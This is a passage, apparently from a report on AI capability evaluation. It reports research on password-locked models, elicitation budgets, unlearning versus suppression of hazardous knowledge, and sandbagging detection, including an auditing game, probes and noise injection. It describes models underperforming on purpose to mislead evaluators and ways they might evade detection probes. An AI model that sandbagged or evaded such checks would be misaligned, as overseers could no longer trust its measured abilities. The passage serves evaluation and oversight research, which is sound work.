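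The researchers then tried to bring out the hidden skill without using the password, and compared the result with the score that the password produces. One can express the comparison as a recovery rate:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model solves 10% of problems when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, the evaluator has no password score to compare against and can't calculate this percentage.

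On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the score the model got when given the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used.

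Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject the researchers had left out when they locked the model wasn't very effective at unlocking the model. It underperformed on such subjects too, because the lock had spread to them.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, scored higher than Llama 7B itself but often far lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous skills by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

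Reinforcement learning without demonstrations, using only a mark for whether each answer was correct, recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and so produced few correct answers to reinforce. An evaluator testing for skill beyond that of any available human could likewise lack both good demonstrations and early correct answers to reinforce.

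These models were small by today's standards, and there are reasons to think they were easy to unlock. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour into them directly, which may have made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden skill. In a toy experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

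Researchers have since built models that should be harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that combines a password with circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. To get an honest performance to compare with the sandbagging, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, because a real evaluator wouldn't have the password. This recovered part of the hidden skill without any training.

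An elicitation method that fails on a password-locked model can clearly miss hidden skills, but even a method that succeeds might miss skills that a model hides in some other way. Redwood Research adds that these tests can only check for abilities that researchers already know how to bring out, because the tests need a known score for comparison.

### Causes missing from the list

The helpful-only argument depends on an adequate list of the ways a model can underperform, and nobody can show that such a list is complete. Redwood Research doesn't claim that its own examples are complete, and some omissions are easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, at least 92% of the unsolved runs on three of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting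 much the same answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A system can also fail for reasons outside the model. McFadyen and colleagues list tight budgets, limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long histories. Helpful-only training fixes none of these, so an evaluator could be right about every behaviour the model has learned and still reach the wrong verdict. Fine-tuning depends less on identifying each cause because it penalises a bad answer whatever the reason, but it doesn't remove a time limit.

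A larger token budget can improve results substantially. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased FrontierMath scores by an average of 12 percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks in AISI's own hacking puzzles were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one model's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. These findings aren't fully independent, because McFadyen and colleagues work at AISI and use some of the same data.

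More tokens don't always help. HealthBench scores rose by only 0.3 points when the budget increased from 16,000 to 10 million tokens. Running out of tokens also doesn't show that the limit caused the failure. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, another set of hacking puzzles, but a substantially larger budget hardly improved its success rate. The model may have spent its tokens on approaches that were never going to work.

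Evaluators can measure the effect of a budget without running new tests by counting only the successes in finished runs that came before some lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this because it compares the same model on the same run, so luck can't explain the difference. On Cybench, success rose with larger budgets. On a set of defensive security tasks, the best model used roughly a tenth of the tokens that some weaker models did. The method can only show what a smaller budget would have missed, so evaluators who suspect that their limit was too low still have to run longer tests.

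### Claude Mythos 5 and the Cooling Tower range

AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence. Anthropic published the results in its June 2026 system card. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It didn't complete Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, although it reached step 21 of 23. It also didn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, where it passed two milestones involving industrial equipment but none of the other five.

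Despite Mythos 5's failure, AISI drew no strong conclusion about whether the model could attack industrial systems on its own. It said that higher token limits would probably improve performance on its tests. Nobody actively defends the test ranges, which makes them easier than real networks in that respect, so the lack of defenders doesn't explain the failure.

An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this doesn't prove that the earlier version would have succeeded with more effort, but a verdict that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range would not have held for the newer version.

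Those three successes are also only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this than Mythos 5. If each model had ten attempts and they were equally capable, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. An evaluator could test the industrial skill more directly by starting the model inside the industrial part of the network, so that it doesn't have to get past the IT sections first.

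Extra effort made little difference on ExploitBench, another test in the system card. The test gives the model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 stages of an attack the model completes. Mythos 5's average score was 10.44 when it made a single uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns, and 10.75 when it received an automatic prompt to keep trying if it stopped early without having gained full control.

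Giving up early therefore explains little of the gap between Mythos 5's score and the maximum. The comparison does not show what more turns, better tools or fine-tuning would have added, since the limit was 300 turns in both sets. Telling the model to continue could also have only a limited effect, because it had already gained full control in more than half of the 41 cases.

### When evaluators may stop

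One possible stopping point is a plateau, where a larger budget no longer improves the score. McFadyen and colleagues define this numerically. If y(B) is the percentage of runs that succeed within B tokens, the rate of improvement at the largest budget tested, the cap, is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Growth can be measured as the number of percentage points a score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, with anything below 1 counted as weak. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, weak growth means the score rose by less than about 0.3 points when the budget last doubled. With five runs at each of 71 hacking puzzles, that allows at most one of the 355 runs to have succeeded in the second half of its budget. None of the ten models examined had growth this weak at 50 million tokens. If scores are still rising when the test ends, they are a lower limit on what the model can do, but an inability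 verdict needs an upper limit.

A plateau can still be misleading, particularly when the success rate stays at zero. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only complete successes and stopped at 10 million would have seen a flat line at zero for every model. AISI also records how many of the range's 32 steps a model completes, which can show that it is still making progress. A turn limit or timeout can also cause a plateau, so evaluators should check for those before deciding that the model can do no better.

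It helps to consider the task's length when choosing the budget. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures come from tasks that at least one AI agent had solved, so they may understate what unsolved tasks require. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more compute stops helping a model solve harder tasks.

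The security company Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That seems sensible for estimating what a task normally costs, but less so for concluding that a system can't do it. An attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more than the lowest cost per success, and the measure can't be calculated if no attempt succeeds.

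A better point to stop testing and conclude that a system can't do a task is when the evaluators have tried harder than the user named in the verdict could. Redwood Research suggests comparing the two sides' labour and skills. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than any likely group of lone terrorists. The test budget also matters. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a test with a much smaller budget wouldn't match what even an amateur could afford.

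The verdict on the coding assistant applies to an employee with basic programming knowledge and one afternoon to spend. The evaluator could reasonably stop once skilled programmers had spent several days on the task without success and their partial progress had levelled off. The evaluator should also have fine-tuned the assistant on good demonstrations and seen no improvement. The employee couldn't do this, but it guards against the possibility that the assistant was performing below its ability.

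This approach works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve. If anyone can download the model, the evaluators would have to try harder than everyone who might work on it, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could do that.

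## Has the capability been removed or only suppressed?

Elicitation cannot bring out a skill that a model does not have. Some developers therefore keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or use unlearning to remove it from a finished model. The model should then fail questions on the subject, but it would fail in much the same way if the knowledge were still in its parameters and only harder to reach. Evaluators need to know whether the knowledge has been removed or suppressed, because suppressed knowledge can come back, sometimes when somebody trains the model for an unrelated purpose.

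### How unlearning works

The developer usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains the material to remove, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains material that the model should keep, such as general biology. Ordinary training makes a text more probable under the model, which lowers a number called the loss. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse on the forget set. This tends to ruin the model, so most methods also train on the retain set in the normal way. One of them, gradient difference, appears in Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, as minimising

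total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

A small α makes the unlearning stronger but does more damage to everything else.

Two other methods are common in the research. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a form of gradient ascent that makes weaker updates on examples to which the model already assigns low probability. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it processes text, when the text concerns the forbidden subject. It is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise.

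These methods train the model until its answers or activations change in the intended way. None of them finds where a fact is stored and deletes it, so the fact may survive the training.

### Why a low score proves little

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, unlearn a tenth of the facts in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in, the original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the original answer, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By both metrics the unlearning had worked, but the model still named the same language in different words, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

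According to Li and colleagues, this happens because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Making one wording less likely makes others more likely, and the ones that gain most tend to be those that were already likely, which are often paraphrases.

A model can also score low because it is damaged. In the same experiments, a model that had undergone gradient ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". It scored zero on every metric, which is the best possible result. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that a model that had never seen the material might still give a sensible and partly correct answer, so a lower score isn't always better.

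Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording but have other problems. Much of the research uses WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge related to weapons but less dangerous. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing gives 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gives 46%, so a model that knows no biology could score well above 25%.

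### Asking in other ways

The easiest stronger test is to ask the same question in a different way. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) examined RMU and one other unlearning method. They found that simply rewording a question, or putting five example questions before it, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold.

Unlearning methods that seem equally effective when a model is questioned directly can perform very differently under jailbreaks. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) applied RMU and simNPO, a variant of NPO, to Llama-3-8B, which had scored 69% on the biology questions. When asked directly, the RMU model scored 25.0% and the simNPO model 26.1%. Under the most effective of several jailbreaks, the RMU model scored 28.1% and the simNPO model 60.1%.

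If a prompt recovers an answer without giving it away, the knowledge must still be in the model. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated jailbreak because its prompts often contained clues. When no prompt works, the evaluator has ruled out only the prompts tried. Prompts may also have failed on the RMU model because it had lost so much knowledge. Its score on 100 harmless questions about neighbouring topics in biology fell from 100% to 26%.

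Evaluators can translate questions to test whether a fact is inaccessible in general or only in the language used for unlearning. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) had a version of Llama 3 unlearn facts about the invented authors in English. The model met TOFU's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi script. Bilingual reviewers judged that 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi-script translations preserved the facts, so poor translation probably doesn't explain the difference.

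Meeting that criterion doesn't prove that the facts are gone. A statistical test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, and the unlearned model passes if the test finds no clear difference. This is weak evidence, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* rejects this kind of result as proof of safety. Failing the test doesn't prove that the facts are still accessible either. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison of methods, models that gradient ascent had made useless also failed, because they didn't resemble a model that had never seen the facts.

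Evaluators can also set tasks that need the knowledge without asking for it directly. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems and later had to unlearn them. It might fail on those exact problems but still use the methods on new ones. Similarly, if the coding assistant's developer had tried to remove its knowledge of how to list the computers on a network, an evaluator could ask it to find the bug in someone else's program for doing so. Success would show that the assistant still has relevant knowledge, but not that the unlearning had failed, because the assistant might have worked out the answer from what it knows about networks in general.

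### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations can contain an answer that its output doesn't. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic technique in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the method records the activations, x, at the option's last token. It then uses questions that the model is known to answer correctly to calculate a direction:

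w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

On a new question, the method picks the option whose activations point most strongly in the direction w. If the model answers wrongly but the method picks the right option, the model probably contains the information needed to identify the right answer. Evaluators can use the method to look for deliberate underperformance, but this section is about what it picks after unlearning.

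In Gemma-2-9B, the reading identified the correct option 85% of the time before RMU and 39% afterwards. The figure was 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer, and the margins of error for 39% and 35% overlap. The reading still identified the correct option 93% of the time in a password-locked model and 90% in one with circuit breaking. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the clearest RMU result comes from a single run.

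A high reading is good evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a low one is harder to interpret, because RMU works by disturbing activations and might lower the reading without removing the knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report some evidence of this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used a simpler activation reading on another model, Zephyr-7B, after RMU, and it found the right answer to only 31.8% of the biology questions. But when they subtracted certain patterns from the activations, without changing any parameters, the model scored 64.7%, about the same as its 64.4% before unlearning.

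Dingeto also successfully trained a model to evade the reading while keeping its knowledge, so the method is only suitable for models that nobody has trained to evade it.

### A short training run

The next test is to train the model a little more and see whether the skill returns. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover the biology knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and six altered the model's parameters or activations. The table shows results for the original model and four of the methods, with scores for long written answers in the last column.

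| Model | Direct questions | Best prompt attack | Best alteration | Long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Testing with prompts alone can mislead evaluators. No prompt raised the score of a model trained with representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, above 28%, but altering the model restored most of the original score. The model trained with tamper attack resistance held up best, but its writing was often not fluent. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning, a very short run, could undo the leading methods.

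In the same study, fine-tuning generally recovered more of the capability than the best prompt attacks did. This makes fine-tuning a useful test even when users will never be able to alter the model. If a short training run recovers little, an undiscovered prompt is less likely to recover a lot, although this is an empirical pattern rather than a guarantee.

Deeb and Roger designed a test in which fine-tuning couldn't teach the model the facts it was tested on. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any of those that came back must have still been in the parameters after unlearning.

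For knowledge from the model's original training, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining. To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger gave a model random birthdays it had never seen, trained it on some of them and tested it on the others. Its accuracy never rose above 31.2%, not far from the 25% expected from guessing.

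The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 57%. Guessing alone would score 25%, and if we subtract that from both scores, the model would still have recovered most of what it knew, about 80%.

Results were different when the researchers fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then had it unlearn them. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training. TOFU is a test of this kind, because models are freshly taught its facts about invented authors.

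Evaluators can test for hidden knowledge by training the model on some of the unlearned facts and checking whether it recovers the others. The test can miss knowledge if the unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because training on some facts might not uncover the rest. It also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

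Fine-tuning can restore a suppressed capability even when the training data doesn't concern the forbidden subject. Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which contains none of the forbidden material. The model's score on the forbidden subject rose from 29.9% to 61.6%. Ten such examples could hardly have taught it that much, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model already.

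### The reference model

A model with no knowledge of a subject will still learn it with enough training, so the speed of relearning means little without a baseline. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of one the main weakness of earlier relearning tests. The natural baseline is a reference model, which the developer trains from scratch in the same way but without the forget set.

The reference model also provides the strictest definition of unlearning. If D is the full training data and F the forget set, then

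unlearning is exact if Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(D without F)

The definition compares distributions because chance in training makes two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to meet this standard, at least approximately. TOFU includes a reference model, although some later studies that use TOFU leave it out. WMDP has no reference model, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed.

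Suppose the developer of the coding assistant has its model unlearn how to map a network. An evaluator trains the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model on the same textbook about networks. After various numbers of training steps, each model answers 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Training steps | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
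|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 27% | 28% |
| 50 | 70% | 55% | 29% |
| 200 | 71% | 66% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 71% | 55% |

Before any training, the unlearned model and the reference score about the same. After 50 steps, the unlearned model has closed (55 − 29) / (70 − 29), or about 63%, of the gap between the reference and the original. The reference needs 4,000 steps to reach 55%, which is 80 times as many. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the difference between 27% and 28% could be chance. The difference between 55% and 29% is too large for that, so the unlearning mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

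Now suppose the reference model had also reached 55% after 50 steps. The rapid return would then show that the subject is easy to learn, and the evaluator would have no evidence that the old knowledge had survived. The developer could fairly claim to have removed it. But misuse would still be a concern, because anyone able to fine-tune the model could give it the skill in 50 steps. Matching the reference model shows that the forget set no longer has an effect, but the model may still be able to do the task, since the reference might be able to do it too.

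A model may relearn slowly even though it still has the knowledge, because some methods aim to make fine-tuning itself harder. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods, RepNoise. After searching widely for good training settings, they recovered as much by fine-tuning the treated model as by fine-tuning the original. An evaluator should therefore search for the best settings for each model separately before comparing how fast they relearn.

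The main drawback of a reference model is its cost. According to Diamant and colleagues, a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Evaluators usually have to use a substitute, such as facts the model never saw, or smaller models trained with and without the material.

### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities on standard tests.

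They then fine-tuned these models on biology papers related to the removed subject, and did the same to unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

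Before this fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models, which had learned the material and then lost access to it, scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice test than the models that had never seen it. An evaluator who looked only at these initial scores would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models had less knowledge of the material.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The same problem arises when a deployed system can look things up. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that material removed from a model may remain in its search index, its stored memories or another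 agent's records. They would test each of these places, and again after updates, before accepting that a system no longer has the information.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large number. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

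Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to answer technical questions but can be offensive without them.

### Two criteria of removal

Researchers disagree about which of these tests a model must pass before the knowledge counts as gone. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the parameters stay the same, and accepts that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. Łucki and colleagues are stricter. They consider unlearning to have failed if even one method recovers a significant part of the knowledge, either without changing the parameters or by training on data that contains little or nothing about the subject. Deeb and Roger define removal more strictly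 still, as leaving no information about the answer in the parameters, although they say that safety may not require this much.

The case for the prompt-based criterion is that it matches what most users can do. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, they can't use knowledge that only comes back through training. The restriction would fail a stricter test even though it holds against every customer.

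Evaluators can't try every prompt, so they can't confirm that no prompt will restore a capability. It is also unclear whether RMU erases capabilities, although Dingeto classifies it that way. Łucki and colleagues used access to the internals of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to find a string of text that, placed before the questions, raised its score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Diamant and colleagues tried several attacks on Zephyr-7B after RMU, including a similar one, but their best result was only 36.4%. The outcome seems to depend on how well somebody carries out the attack or on how RMU was applied.

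The stricter criterion depends less on finding the right prompt. It also covers accidents, such as a customer bringing back restricted knowledge by fine-tuning a model on company documents. However, evaluators need access to the model's parameters to apply it, and they have to decide how much training counts as light.

The right criterion depends on who will rely on the verdict. A company that only offers access to a model through its own website can use the prompt-based criterion, though it should probably also run a short fine-tuning test, because fine-tuning often exposes abilities that prompts miss. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model needs the stricter criterion, including tests with harmless data. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, or assessing what would happen if they were stolen, needs the stricter criterion too and should also test training on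 the forbidden subject itself, because attackers won't limit themselves to unrelated data. Someone with a legal right to have their data deleted needs a comparison with a reference model, because their claim concerns the data's influence on the model rather than the model's abilities.

A checkable verdict on the coding assistant might be, "After 200 steps of fine-tuning on a networking textbook, with the best settings found, the model answers no more than 35% of the test questions correctly, compared with 32% for a model trained without the material." It wouldn't be enough to write that the developer had removed the assistant's knowledge of network mapping.

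## What if the model is holding back?

A short training run can bring back a skill that a model seemed to have lost, but this doesn't show why the model failed before. The model may have been sandbagging, which means holding back in a way that misleads the evaluator.

Sandbagging is harder to spot than most misbehaviour. An evaluator can check a false statement against the facts and find a forbidden action in the logs. But as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, sandbagging is performance below the model's true capability, which the evaluator may not know.

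### How sandbagging could arise

A model might work out for itself that a high score would have consequences that conflict with its goals. For example, the coding assistant might read in a company document that its developer retrains any version that can map a network, and then write a broken program on purpose. It would have to recognise the test, see what depends on the score and make a convincing mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which leading models already had many of the abilities involved.

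A model may hold back to prevent harm rather than to preserve itself. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models knowingly gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology to avoid disclosing anything harmful. That may be good behaviour when a stranger is asking, but the resulting score underestimates what the model could do for someone who had trained the reluctance away.

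A developer could also train a model to fail under conditions the developer chooses, perhaps to get it past a regulator. The model would then underperform without needing any motive of its own.

Sandbagging can also arise by accident. Shallow unlearning can hide a skill that the developer believes it has removed. Training against refusals can also hide a skill if it only corrects explicit refusals, because the model may learn to give a poor answer where it used to decline. This is a problem for evaluators who rely on helpful-only models, which can be made with this kind of training.

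### Demonstrations in artificial settings

van der Weij (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, concluded early on that capability evaluations are vulnerable. The researchers showed that leading models, when prompted to do so, could underperform on dangerous tests while keeping their general performance. They had only mediocre success in training a model to give the answers that a weaker one would give.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes later experiments that used prompts to make models more aware that they were being tested, and the models deliberately underperformed more. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they would hold back, then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that tests with structured, checkable output may therefore be more reliable, but this protection seems limited. When Jang and colleagues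 trained a model to underperform on programming tasks, it passed about 20% of the test cases instead of about 65%.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the motive, the instruction or the training. The results show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so when nobody has set them up to.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a game that tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

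Both sandbaggers were password-locked, so the red team could prove that the hidden skill existed. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. The honest models could score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team could also train harmless quirks into any of the five models. One honest model, Maple, sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning.

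The blue team received the models' parameters and test results. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four, because a real evaluator may have only one model to judge. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model. It also had to support every accusation with evidence the referee found clear enough.

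The first phase lasted 160 person-hours, during which the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. The second lasted 80 person-hours, and the team could train the models on up to sixteen correct demonstrations. The team didn't learn its first results until the whole game was over. The table gives the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

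| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Training later showed that Cedar was holding back and helped the team clear Maple, but the team also dropped its correct suspicion of Oak.

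Calling all five models honest would have given three right answers. But luck matters with so few models, and tossing a coin for each would give one or no right answers about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also think the blue team probably exaggerated its percentages because of the rules for winning. The two estimates of 49% counted as verdicts of honesty, although they were close to "don't know".

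The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial game, with simpler models and 40 person-hours. It identified one of the two sandbagging models from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and made no false accusations.

### What transcripts and answers revealed

Blue team members read transcripts and used AI agents to look for odd behaviour. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered eight, which looks like an ordinary mistake. With the password, it correctly answered eleven.

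The honest models looked more suspicious than the ones that were holding back. One AI agent noted that Baobab had scored 49.9% on a test and suggested that it might be aiming for a score that was neither too weak nor too strong. The team found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Yew was a copy of the small reference model, padded with layers that do nothing so that it appeared larger.

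Changing the prompts also misled the team. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other standing instructions, including some, such as Bible verses, that shouldn't have helped an honest model. Many prompts raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', or more. An 8-point gain on the hacking puzzles correctly pointed to Oak, but many other gains were false alarms.

Asking a model whether it sandbags doesn't settle the matter either. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports several models' answers to eleven yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model, falsely confessed on three of them, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six. The larger model claimed to sandbag on hacking puzzles when it had tools, as Oak actually did. The red team had built Oak from that same model, so a confession from Oak would have been weak evidence.

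Multiple-choice tests offer another clue. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a method that clinical psychologists use to detect faked memory loss and similar complaints. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as if they were guessing, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 correct answers and gets 17 or fewer less than 5% of the time.

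*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform didn't score well below chance. Llama-3-8B chose answers mostly by their position in the list, a pattern evaluators can look for by shuffling the options. So a score near chance isn't evidence against sandbagging, though a score well below chance is good evidence for it.

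### Probes and random noise

The blue team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. It instructed each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded the activations while the model processed true or false statements, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. It then ran the probes during the capability tests.

Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers found that the scores fell when Cedar received its password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. So the probe had probably detected something related to sandbagging. A puzzling exception was noughts and crosses, where the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

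The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Baobab's quirks set off false alarms. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe didn't work, but the team discovered this in time when they told Oak to sandbag and its deception score didn't rise.

Another method adds random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can also disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. Tice (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reports that adding noise brought out the full performance of Mistral Large 120B when the model was underperforming without being told to.

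After the game, the researchers tried this on Cedar and Oak and calculated

improvement ratio = best score at any noise level / score without noise

The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. For models that had only been told to sandbag, it was typically about 2. The difference between 1.09 and 1.04 is too small to identify a sandbagger confidently, especially because the formula takes the best of many noisy runs, so luck alone can push the ratio above 1.

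### Training on one correct demonstration

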